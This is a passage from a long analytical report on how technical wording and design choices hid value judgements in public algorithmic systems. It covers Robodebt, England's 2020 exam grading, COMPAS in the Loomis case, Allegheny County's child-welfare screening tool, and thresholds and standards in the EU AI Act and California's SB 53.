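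The benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the scheme used the tax office's annual figures. It divided a year's pay equally among the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, the scheme treated the difference as under-reported income. The person could then try to prove otherwise, and received a demand for repayment if they couldn't.

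Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. Suppose also that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | $0 | $600 |
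| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | $150 | $150 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | None | $450 |

She reported her earnings honestly and received exactly what the law allowed. But averaging moves half of her pay into the months when she had none, so she appears to owe 13 × $450, or $5,850. If she had really earned the average every fortnight, the government would also owe her $150 for each fortnight she worked, but the scheme checked only for overpayments.

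The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from several years earlier. Somebody had to bear the cost when a payslip was missing, and under the scheme's design it was the person who had claimed the benefit. That was a value judgement, which ministers could have discussed without any technical knowledge.

The description of the proposal changed as the proposal moved through the government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces the stages and quotes the Royal Commission's findings. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services advised on policy and law.

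Officials at Human Services first called it the "PAYG Clean Up", after pay-as-you-go, the system for deducting tax from wages. In 2014 Social Services obtained legal advice that using averages to work out entitlements might not be consistent with the legislation.

On February 12, 2015, Human Services sent a minute to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services. The Royal Commission read the minute as making clear that averaging was a new way of calculating debts, would probably get people's fortnightly income wrong, and needed a change in the law. The minute also linked averaging to the scheme's size of 866,857 checks and about $1 billion in savings. Morrison authorised further work on February 20.

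The departments then renamed the scheme "Online Compliance Intervention" and put it in a budget proposal called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments", one of 51 from the social services portfolio. The cabinet's spending committee approved it on March 25, less than five weeks after Morrison's decision. The document it approved didn't mention averaging or the legal problem.

Morrison had therefore received a written warning about both, but his colleagues on the committee could not have learned of either from the budget document. The Royal Commission found that he understood the proposal involved averaging. He told the commission that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice, but it rejected that evidence as untrue.

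Technical vocabulary explains very little of this. "Income averaging" is a plain phrase, and anybody who can follow the table above can see what is wrong with the method. The February minute shows that officials could describe the method and the legal obstacle well enough. Their later titles were vague but not technical, and plainer wording would not have helped because the important sentence was missing.

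The wording is also unlikely to have been careless, because so many people worked on the text. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. It classed this as serious corrupt conduct. According to this finding, some of the officials who might have warned the cabinet had been deceived.

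The Royal Commission similarly found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. In February 2017 the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice on averaging. It received the 2014 advice, a newer and more favourable one, and an explanation that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that this explanation was false, and that officials had deliberately withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have exposed it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply.

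The Royal Commission raised the possibility that Morrison either knew the proposal would mislead the cabinet or dishonestly avoided an obvious question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that he and three officials had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. That finding does not settle whether he failed to ask, because a minister can neglect to ask a question without being corrupt.

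If the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme is right about what Morrison understood, the rival explanation fits him better than any theory about wording. Judging by the written proposal, it doesn't fit the other ministers on the committee. They could have asked how the scheme calculated debts, but nothing in the proposal, which was one of 51, suggested a legal problem. The commission recommended that every such proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, with any legal advice on that point attached. That would deal with legal information being left out of a proposal, which a rule about plain English would not.

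### England's 2020 grades: what "standardisation" did

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to award A-levels, which decide most university places, and GCSEs, which pupils usually take at 16. It asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

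Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method in great detail. The main constraint came from the education secretary, who told Ofqual on March 31 that the distribution of grades should follow "a similar profile to that in previous years". Teachers' A-level grades were far more generous than that.

| A-level grades in England | 2019 results | Teachers' grades, 2020 |
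|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| A or above | 25.2% | 37.7% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 64.9% |

Ofqual's model predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, and then handed them out in the order of the teachers' ranking. The prediction for each grade was

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

where *c* is the share of the school's students who reached that grade or better in recent years, which for A-levels meant the last three. The term in brackets adjusts for a stronger or weaker group. It compares the share that national patterns would predict for this year's students, given their GCSE results (*q*), with the same prediction for the earlier students (*p*). The model gave less weight to this adjustment when many students had no earlier results on record, so *r* is the proportion who did, taking whichever of the two groups had the lower figure.

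In Ofqual's worked example, 19.1% of a school's recent students got an A or better. National patterns predict 22.5% for the current group and 18.8% for the earlier one, and *r* is 0.89. The prediction is therefore 19.1 + 0.89 × 3.7, or about 22.4%. There are 35 students this year, so roughly the top eight in the ranking get an A or A*. The same calculation at the bottom of the scale puts about 3% of the group below the lowest pass, which is one student. Whoever the teacher ranked last would fail, even if the teacher expected that student to pass. (Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* includes later steps that set grade boundaries for the whole subject, so a student close to a boundary could still move.)

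The teachers' grades do not appear in this formula. For larger classes, the model discarded them and kept only the teachers' rankings, which is hard to guess from the word "standardisation". Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades Guidance for Teachers Students Parents and Carers* (2020) promised to put all the teachers' grades "through an external standardisation process" so that they were comparable between schools. Ofqual also likened the process to moderation, the normal check on how teachers mark coursework. A parent would reasonably think that the model started with the teacher's grade and corrected it.

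After its consultation, Ofqual announced that the process would place "more weight" on a school's past results than on the teachers' grades. This was closer to the truth, but still misleading, because in a large class the process gave all the weight to past results, adjusted for the group's ability.

Small classes needed different treatment because a handful of past results is a poor guide to the next student. Ofqual combined the size of this year's class, *n*, and the number of past students, *m*, into a single effective size:

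*H* = 2 / (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

If *H* was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, Ofqual used the model's distribution. Between those values, Ofqual blended the two, giving the teachers' grades steadily less weight as *H* rose. Three invented classes show the effect.

| Students this year | Past students | Effective size | Weight on teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 100% |
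| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 0% |

Because teachers had been generous, this rule favoured students in small classes. Ofqual expected this and considered lowering everyone else's grades to keep the national totals level, but decided that doing so would unfairly penalise students in larger classes. The advantage was large in some subjects. In Latin, 72% of schools had groups small enough to keep the teachers' grades, and results at grade A were 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In biology, only 8% of schools had groups that small, and the difference was 0.6 points.

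The share of final A-level results at grade A and above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019, but about ten points lower than teachers had submitted, a difference of roughly 72,000 top grades. About 39% of all A-level grades were lower than the teacher's. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) instead emphasised that 96.4% of grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. This is accurate but not very reassuring, because a student can lose a university place over a single grade, and lowering every grade in the country by one would score 100% on the same measure.

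Results came out on August 13, and students protested, many of them because their school's past record had decided their grades. A notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) records the decision on August 17 to award the teachers' grades instead. FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that students ultimately received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told the House of Commons education committee that September that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept such a system.

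Ofqual had made its plan public. Its first consultation drew more than 12,500 responses. When asked, 89% supported the aims of standardisation and 54% supported relying more on statistics than on teachers' grades. In late July Ofqual (2020) wrote to head teachers that it would use a statistical model to maintain standards. Its fact sheet *Standardising grades in summer 2020* (2020) directed readers to longer guidance and videos.

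But the consultation was about principles, and people could agree that grades should be comparable between schools without realising that a school with no recent A* grades and a similar group of students would probably get none this time. Ofqual had tested its model on 2019 data, but it published those tests in a technical report released alongside the grades. The patients who objected to the kidney plan in Dallas had a chart showing who would lose out while it was still a proposal. Students in England had nothing equivalent, and Ofqual had told schools not to disclose the teachers' grades to them. After the consultation, Ofqual also amended its aims to make clear that being easy to explain mattered less than the other aims.

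"Standardisation", "more weight" and "within one grade" look more like careless wording than deliberate concealment. The specialists who used them knew what they meant and had little time. Even so, the rival explanation is stronger here than in either of the other cases. The education secretary had asked in plain words for a grade distribution like that of earlier years. Ofqual wrote that some students would inevitably get lower grades than they would have earned, and that this was more harmful than the opposite mistake. It weighed that harm against the credibility of the grades and fairness to students in other years, and chose to keep the overall results close to normal. The people in charge knew they had made a value judgement, but they misjudged how it would look to an 18-year-old whose university application had been rejected.

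### Motive and hindsight

The Boeing minutes are unusual among internal documents because they record the reason for the wording as well as the wording. Even so, Boeing emphasizes the team's decision to keep the name MCAS, while the committee emphasizes the plan for describing it to outsiders.

Robodebt shows how much a conclusion about motive depends on who is judging and by what standard. The Royal Commission made adverse findings about six people and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided not to act on any of the referrals. After its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest, the anti-corruption commission investigated, held 35 days of private hearings, and found that two of the six had engaged in corrupt conduct. It also concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove that either had committed a crime, partly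 because courts cannot use key admissions they made to it. An inquiry that can compel testimony may get closer to what someone was thinking, but a court may never be able to test what it finds.

Hindsight affects which documents seem important. In June 2016 a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activations of MCAS were a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot might fight the software and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. After the crashes, the reply reads like a description of what happened. But it was one of many thousands of exchanges in which engineers decide what is worth pursuing, and an investigator who knows about the crashes will find it much more easily than a manager could have at the time.

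The Ofqual report has less of this problem because Ofqual finished it before the reversal. Ofqual ends the report by predicting that the results will have met their aim of letting students move on to the next stage of their lives. Because the report also defends Ofqual's own work, it is good evidence of what the regulator believed but weaker evidence of whether the model was fair.

Inquiries follow disasters, so they don't show how often similar wording or omissions do no harm. Manufacturers may often describe a new feature as an extension of an old one to save on training, and the planes may fly safely for decades. Some of the other 50 proposals in the 2015 social services budget may have left out a legal doubt that later proved groundless. Without knowing how common such cases are, nobody can say how strong a warning sign the wording was in the cases that were investigated.

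## Records and interviews: what officials know about the systems they use

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), American law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman made public-records requests about six prediction programs in everyday use by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm, including every factor and its weight, and substantial detail about how it was developed.

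Mulligan and Bamberger, who argue that design choices make policy, summarise the other results. In most cases, an agency's documents showed that it had no access to the algorithm or its design. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how anyone would judge its success. Of 16 courts that received requests about one risk assessment tool, only one provided any information, and most of the others claimed a legal exemption.

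Technical vocabulary explains very little of this, because officials can't misread a document they never received, and agencies can write down what a program is for without technical terms. The missing statements of purpose suggest that nobody was interested enough to write them, while the courts refused for legal reasons. A records request also shows only what an agency has on file and will release, not everything its officials know. An official may have learned a good deal from a supplier's demonstration and never written it down.

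### *Loomis* and the word "norming"

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving a stolen car during a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included a chart from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, with three bars rating his risk of different kinds of reoffending from one to ten. All three showed a high risk. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

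Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS took his gender into account. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the case in 2016, the two sides still disagreed about how the tool used gender, because its supplier, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that the tool counted gender as a "criminogenic factor", one that raises a person's predicted risk of crime. The state replied that men and women got the same assessment, and that the tool then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender.

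Norming turns a raw score into a rank within a reference group. Suppose, with invented figures, that a man and a woman give identical answers and get the same raw score. Their score is higher than those of 70 men in a group of 100 men and 90 women in a group of 100 women. The tool ranks the raw scores in whichever group it uses and gives a final score from 1 for the lowest tenth to 10 for the highest.

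| How the tool treats gender | Man's final score | Woman's final score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and ranks everyone together | 9 | 9 |
| Ranks each person within their own gender (norming) | 8 | 10 |
| Adds points for being male, then ranks everyone together | 9 | 9 or lower |

The last two methods both "take gender into account", but they can have opposite effects. Norming gives the man a lower score than the woman, while extra points for being male can give him a higher one. If the state was right, and men's raw scores tend to be higher than women's, norming could have given Loomis a lower score than a tool that ignored gender.

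Norming also changes what a score means. The woman's 10 shows that she ranks high among women. If women reoffend less often than men, her 10 may represent a lower chance of reoffending than a man's 10, but a judge who didn't know about the norming could easily treat the two as equal. Someone has to decide whether it is fairer to compare her with other women or with everybody, which can't be determined from the statistics.

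The court never established which method COMPAS used to account for gender. It still held that the tool's use of gender "promotes accuracy" and so benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It reasoned that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women. That is a serious argument for using gender in some way, but the judges could not check whether it applied to COMPAS's method.

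Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin deliberated about gender when it bought the tool. They point out that Northpointe's guide for practitioners doesn't mention norming. The guide does list eight "normative subgroups", four for each gender, which may be what the state meant by norming.

A plain definition of norming would have helped the judges ask whom the tool had compared Loomis with. But their difficulty came more from secrecy than from vocabulary, since even a statistics professor could not have answered that question from the documents. The federal lawyers who later advised the US Supreme Court not to hear the case hadn't seen the COMPAS report. In the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, they noted that state law kept the report sealed and that they had relied on the Wisconsin court's description of it.

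The Wisconsin court had also refused, without giving a reason, to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who had dissented from the refusal, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked, and few answers were available. "The court needed all the help it could get," she added. As the supplier, Northpointe would have written a partisan brief and might still have withheld its formula, but it could at least have explained the terms.

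Abrahamson wanted trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered its scores. She acknowledged that these judges face many demands with relatively few resources. A judge with a full list of sentencing hearings may not have time to question a score on a bar chart and may simply accept it, even if the supplier has labelled the chart clearly.

The judges in the case also disagreed about legal vocabulary. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack complained that the main opinion used "consider" and "rely on" as if they meant the same thing. She wrote separately, citing dictionary definitions, to insist that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not rely on it for the sentence. How much a secret score should influence someone's time in prison is a value judgement, and the judges making it had blurred it by using two everyday verbs interchangeably.

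The court ordered that future presentence reports warn judges that COMPAS's method is secret, that there may be racial disparities in its scores, and that the scores describe groups, not individuals. None of the required warnings mentions gender. One is that risk tools must be "constantly monitored and re-normed", though the court itself had been unable to establish what "re-normed" meant.

### What Allegheny County's disclosures left out

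Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, could answer the questions that the Wisconsin court could not. Since August 2016, its child-welfare staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when a hotline caller reports that a child may be neglected. (State law already requires them to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect.) The tool uses government records, including jail, juvenile probation, mental health and public benefits data, to produce a risk score that helps staff decide whether to investigate.

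Allegheny County consulted residents and commissioned outside evaluations and an ethical review. Its Department of Human Services agreed with the reviewers, in *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), that there would be "significant ethical issues in not using" the tool because it was more accurate than existing decisions.

*The Devil is in the Details* (Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, 2023), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, is the fullest independent check of the model. The county gave the researchers anonymised records of hotline referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, and the weights for several versions of the model. They mainly studied the version in use in July 2021 and focused on three design choices.

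**How to combine children's scores.** The model estimates the chance that each child will enter foster care within two years. The software converts this into a score from 1 to 20, with each number covering a twentieth of the children in the test data. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%, although fewer than half of the children who score 20 are later removed from home. Call screeners see only the highest score in the household, or a label based partly on it. If anyone in the household scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the label is "high risk" and staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrules it.

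The ACLU team gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose risk scores are 5, 10 and 18, respectively. The call was about the five-year-old, whose score is low, but the 15-year-old's score makes the whole family high-risk.

The more children a family has, the more likely it is that at least one will reach the threshold score of 18. By design, 15% of the children in the test data score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance would be 15% for a family with one child, 39% with three and 56% with five. The real increase is smaller because siblings share parents and records.

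The auditors calculated that this rule would label 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. When they scored people individually, the two groups had similar shares at every score except 1 and 20. Black households also had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children, so family size didn't account for the gap.

The developers reported the tool's performance child by child. When the auditors measured it by household, which is closer to how the county uses it, they sometimes found less accurate rankings, more false positives and wider racial gaps. A reader of the published weights couldn't have discovered this, because the household rule applies after the model runs.

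When choosing which records to include, the county wanted to use as much information as possible. To see what each source of data added, the auditors retrained the model without it. They judged the result by the developers' own measure, AUC, the probability that the model ranks a child who was later removed from home above one who wasn't. The AUC was 0.739 with all the data and 0.737 without the juvenile probation records.

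Accepting that small loss would have spared some families an investigation. Among households with a juvenile probation record, the share that the tool labelled high-risk would have fallen by more than 10%. Such a record appeared in 27% of referrals of Black households and 9% of referrals of other households.

Mental health records had a similarly small effect on AUC. The auditors found people whose data matched except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a history with public behavioural health services. Where there was such a history, scores were up to three points higher. Families who use private care probably don't appear in these records, so two parents with the same diagnosis could get different scores depending on who paid for the treatment.

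Some variables permanently mark a person who has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A parent who was jailed years ago keeps that mark even if they were never convicted. In the data, 97% of Black households and 80% of other households had at least one of the benefits marks. Without any of these permanent marks, the AUC was again 0.737.

These results show that the developers could have chosen among several models that ranked children about equally well but treated families differently. Removing the data could still do harm, because AUC averages over the whole ranking, while the county's rule takes effect at 18, and even a small change near that line could mean missing a child in danger. Removing the permanent marks also did little to reduce the racial gap. Among referrals with five or more people, the gap between Black and other households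 fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

The records also date from before the county introduced the tool, so the figures show what the tool would have recommended, not what staff did. The ACLU campaigns on these issues, which influenced what it chose to examine, but another team with the same data could check the calculations.

The county had disclosed more than any other jurisdiction that Brauneis and Goodman approached, but its files couldn't show what a different model would have done, so someone had to build one to find out. Other facts were public but hard to recognise as important. In a footnote on page 14 of a 2017 report, the developers described their cut-off for selecting variables as "rather arbitrary". The words are easy to understand, but to see why they mattered, a reader had to know that the cut-off could determine whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis affected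 the score.

Plain wording has also caused confusion. On the public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County officials describe the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The version the auditors studied predicted removal to foster care, which is a decision by the authorities. Some children suffer harm and stay at home, and others may enter foster care when help with housing would have been enough. "Harm" is easier to understand than "placement within two years of referral", but unless the county has since changed what the tool predicts, the word hides the choice of what to predict.

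### The replies from the county and its developers

The ACLU team asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. The closest the county came to a reply was slightly earlier, when it answered reporters' questions about the tool's use of disability data. Civil-rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were looking into the same issue, according to *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* (Ho and Burke, 2023). The county told the reporters that this data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. It also said it had updated the tool several times and had sometimes removed such data.

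Two of the developers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, deferred to the county's answers about how the algorithm worked. That March, an Associated Press story carried by KTVZ reported that a county spokesman did not answer detailed questions about criticisms of the data, including the ACLU's.

The complaint was that it is unfair to treat a diagnosis as a warning sign even if it predicts removal. The county said the data is "predictive", which answers a statistical question instead. The Wisconsin judges reasoned similarly when they approved the use of gender because it promoted accuracy, and so did the ethics reviewers when they argued that a more accurate tool ought to be used. Once officials had established that a tool was "accurate" or "predictive", they tended to treat the ethical question as largely answered. This pattern is the clearest sign in these cases that technical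 language can lead officials away from a value judgement.

The county may instead have understood the objection and decided that finding children in danger matters more. Its remark about extra support suggests that it saw an investigation partly as a way to offer help, though a family that fears losing a child is unlikely to see it that way. If this was the county's reasoning, it made a value judgement and defended it in statistical terms.

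The call screeners, who use the tool every day, don't see which facts produced a family's score, and research cited by the ACLU team suggests that they often have to guess. Some disregard a high score if they think it mainly reflects poverty. Even so, their decisions led to a smaller racial gap than following the tool strictly would have. A list of what raised a family's score might help them more than a lesson on AUC.

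### How officials see their own role

Officials and engineers may not agree on what counts as AI. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, while the policy documents tended to define AI by comparison with human thinking or behaviour. Allegheny's tool is a statistical formula that adds up weighted facts about a family. It doesn't resemble human thinking, so a law written with humanlike machines in mind could easily fail to cover it.

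This is direct evidence of a difference in vocabulary, and that difference affects which systems get regulated. It is weaker evidence of what individual policymakers understand, because committees and lawyers often write policy documents. A minister who signs one may understand the subject better or worse than the document's definition suggests.

Even specialists who want to understand each other have trouble with technical language. The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* describes a survey, taken before the November 2024 workshop, of the leaders of American research projects that combined computing with law and social science. The leaders said that their disciplines often used the same words for different things, and that it took time to understand one another. Teams with experience of such collaborations had less trouble. An official who has to approve a contract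 is likely to have less help and much less time than these researchers, who had grants and a shared project.

Workshop participants also discussed earlier research which found that many failures to comply with the law happen because software developers don't know their legal duties or are confused about them. They attributed this partly to a habit of treating compliance as a matter for lawyers, not engineers. If officials leave the settings to engineers and engineers leave the law to lawyers, neither officials nor engineers may give proper attention to a threshold that affects people's rights.

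*Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (Nouws, 2026), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, looks at how public servants understand their part in this. The research was partly a response to the Dutch childcare allowances scandal, in which the authorities used an algorithm and falsely accused parents of fraud. Nouws observed a consortium, interviewed design teams and discussed early results with practitioners in workshops. He also ran a simulation to test possible improvements, with questionnaires before and after.

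Nouws treats an algorithmic system as a combination of software, rules and people, so designing one includes deciding how these fit together. By this definition, many public servants are designers. In Allegheny, for example, county officials didn't need to write any code to help develop the policy under which a household's scores can lead to a compulsory investigation. Nouws concludes that public servants underestimate their influence on a system as long as they don't see themselves as its designers.

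This offers an explanation that doesn't depend on jargon. A manager could know exactly what a false positive is and still believe it is someone else's job to decide how many are acceptable. Better definitions wouldn't change that belief, but changing the manager's job description might. Nouws also points out that automation moves discretion from front-line staff to the people who design the system. A manager who sees design as the engineers' work may therefore leave them to make decisions that the department's own staff used to make.

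Nouws begins the first chapter with a passage by Herman Tjeenk Willink, a Dutch minister of state, about the chronic lack of room for reflection in government. Tjeenk Willink writes that many politicians and public servants would like this to change but are trapped in their own "rationality, language and time". Interviews and observation are good ways to discover such pressures, but researchers can't easily separate the pressures this way, because the officials who think of design as engineers' work also hear about it in engineers' language, usually when they are busy.

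## Legal texts: value choices inside AI standards and thresholds

Legislators can write a value judgement into law, or choose a broad word and leave somebody else to apply it. European legislators did both in the AI Act of 2024. Its strictest product rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applications or helps decide who gets benefits. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name.

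Those duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. On July 27, 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### A risk that somebody judges acceptable

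Under Article 9, a provider must identify and reduce the risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The passive verb leaves out who judges. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes the Act online, adds a plain-language summary in which the remaining risk must be "acceptable". The summary is easier to read, but it omits the only words that show somebody has to make a judgement.

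In practice the provider first judges whether a risk is acceptable, though a regulator or court may later disagree. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a standard to guide providers. Their May 2026 draft, *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Suppose two companies sell software that filters job applications, and 5,000 qualified people a year apply through each product. One company decides that its filter may wrongly reject 2% of them, or 100 people. The other allows 10%, or 500 people. Both criteria are objective, since anyone with the test results can check whether a filter meets them. Article 9 also requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", so the second company couldn't keep its 10% limit just to avoid the work of lowering it. But it could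 argue that a lower limit would let through far more unqualified applicants and make the filter useless to employers. Deciding how many qualified people may lose a fair chance at a job to save recruiters' time is a value judgement, and the company makes it on the applicants' behalf.

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Engineers have long used methods based on this idea to assess the risk of physical injury. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European work on standards, notes that comparable methods for fundamental rights are lacking. One difficulty is that European courts usually ask whether an interference with a right was necessary and proportionate, not how often it happens.

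The draft has an annex on setting criteria for fundamental rights, but it is marked "informative". In standards, this means a provider can ignore it and still comply, while a "normative" passage is binding. A minister who looked at the contents page would see that the draft covers fundamental rights and could easily miss that this part is optional.

### An appropriate level of accuracy

Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as a system's ability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it describes as one of several possible measures.

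The Commission's careful definition makes it clear that somebody has to choose a measure. A policymaker who knew only the everyday meaning of the word might take a high score as proof that a system complies, even if the system was a fraud detector that flagged nobody.

The Commission asked for standards under which providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own accuracy metrics and levels, taking the risks to people into account. It also wants the standards to include measures for particular kinds of system "where justified". Until they do, a company can decide whether to emphasise precision or recall and how high the figure should be, which amounts to deciding who should be better protected from the system's mistakes. The Act requires the company to declare its chosen metrics and levels in the instructions for use. An employer who buys a hiring filter will receive those instructions,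 but a rejected applicant probably won't.

The definition also takes the system's task as given, so it does not restrict the choice of target variable, such as the choice to predict re-arrest instead of reoffending.

### Ten to the power of 25

European legislators set a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

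An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Engineers often estimate the total for a language model as

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where weights are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the model does about two operations per weight to process the text and about four more to work out how the weight should change. Three invented models show where the line falls. The last column gives the equivalent line in California.

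| Weights | Tokens | Training operations | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above California's line (10^26)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 0.9 × 10^25 | No | No |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 12 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The first two models might be almost equally capable, but the developer of the second must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

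The figure measures computation as a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for danger, and neither link is reliable. Suppose better training methods let developers reach the same ability each year with a third of the computation. A model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train this year would take 0.9 × 10^25 next year and fall below the threshold without being any less capable. Cleaner data or training a small model on a larger one's answers can have a similar effect. The Act's preamble counts computation used to improve a model before release, including to generate artificial training data. It doesn't count what happens after release, when the same model may do much better because it works longer on each question or can use a search engine.

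Legislators had good reasons to use the figure anyway. A developer can calculate it before training ends, whereas tests of capability come later and people can dispute their design. Under the Act, a developer can also argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on criteria such as test results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

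No calculation can determine the 10^25 threshold, however. A lower threshold would burden more developers of harmless models, while a higher one would miss more of the dangerous ones. Setting it requires deciding how much unexamined risk the public should bear to spare developers the expense, and in this case the legislators made that decision themselves.

In SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California's legislators chose a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU AI Act's. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Anyone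 can ask why the figure is 50 and not 20, but each large developer sets its own thresholds for deciding whether a model is capable enough to pose such a risk. The developer must publish its approach, so outsiders can at least read it.

Congress had passed nothing comparable by December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. If one became law, federal officials would have more say over what "dangerous" means than California officials do, but they would still need to define the word with tests and cut-offs.

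### How a harmonised standard is written

A provider may prove in its own way that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act, but following a harmonised standard is usually easier. This is a European technical standard, and a product that follows it is presumed to meet the law. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) call these standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance" in *European AI Standards*.

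The European Commission described the process in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists what the standards must cover.
2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write a draft. For AI they work in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21.
3. The draft goes out for public comment, and the national bodies vote on it.
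4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the presumption apply.

Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on JTC 21. They explain the law to the experts but don't vote or write the text. The Commission can refuse a finished standard, but it told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

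These checks have found at least one confusion over a word. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could not satisfy the Act's rules on quality management, partly because "risk" means different things in the two texts. In management standards, risk usually concerns an organisation's own objectives, while in the Act it means harm to people. A company could manage the first kind of risk very well and still harm job applicants.

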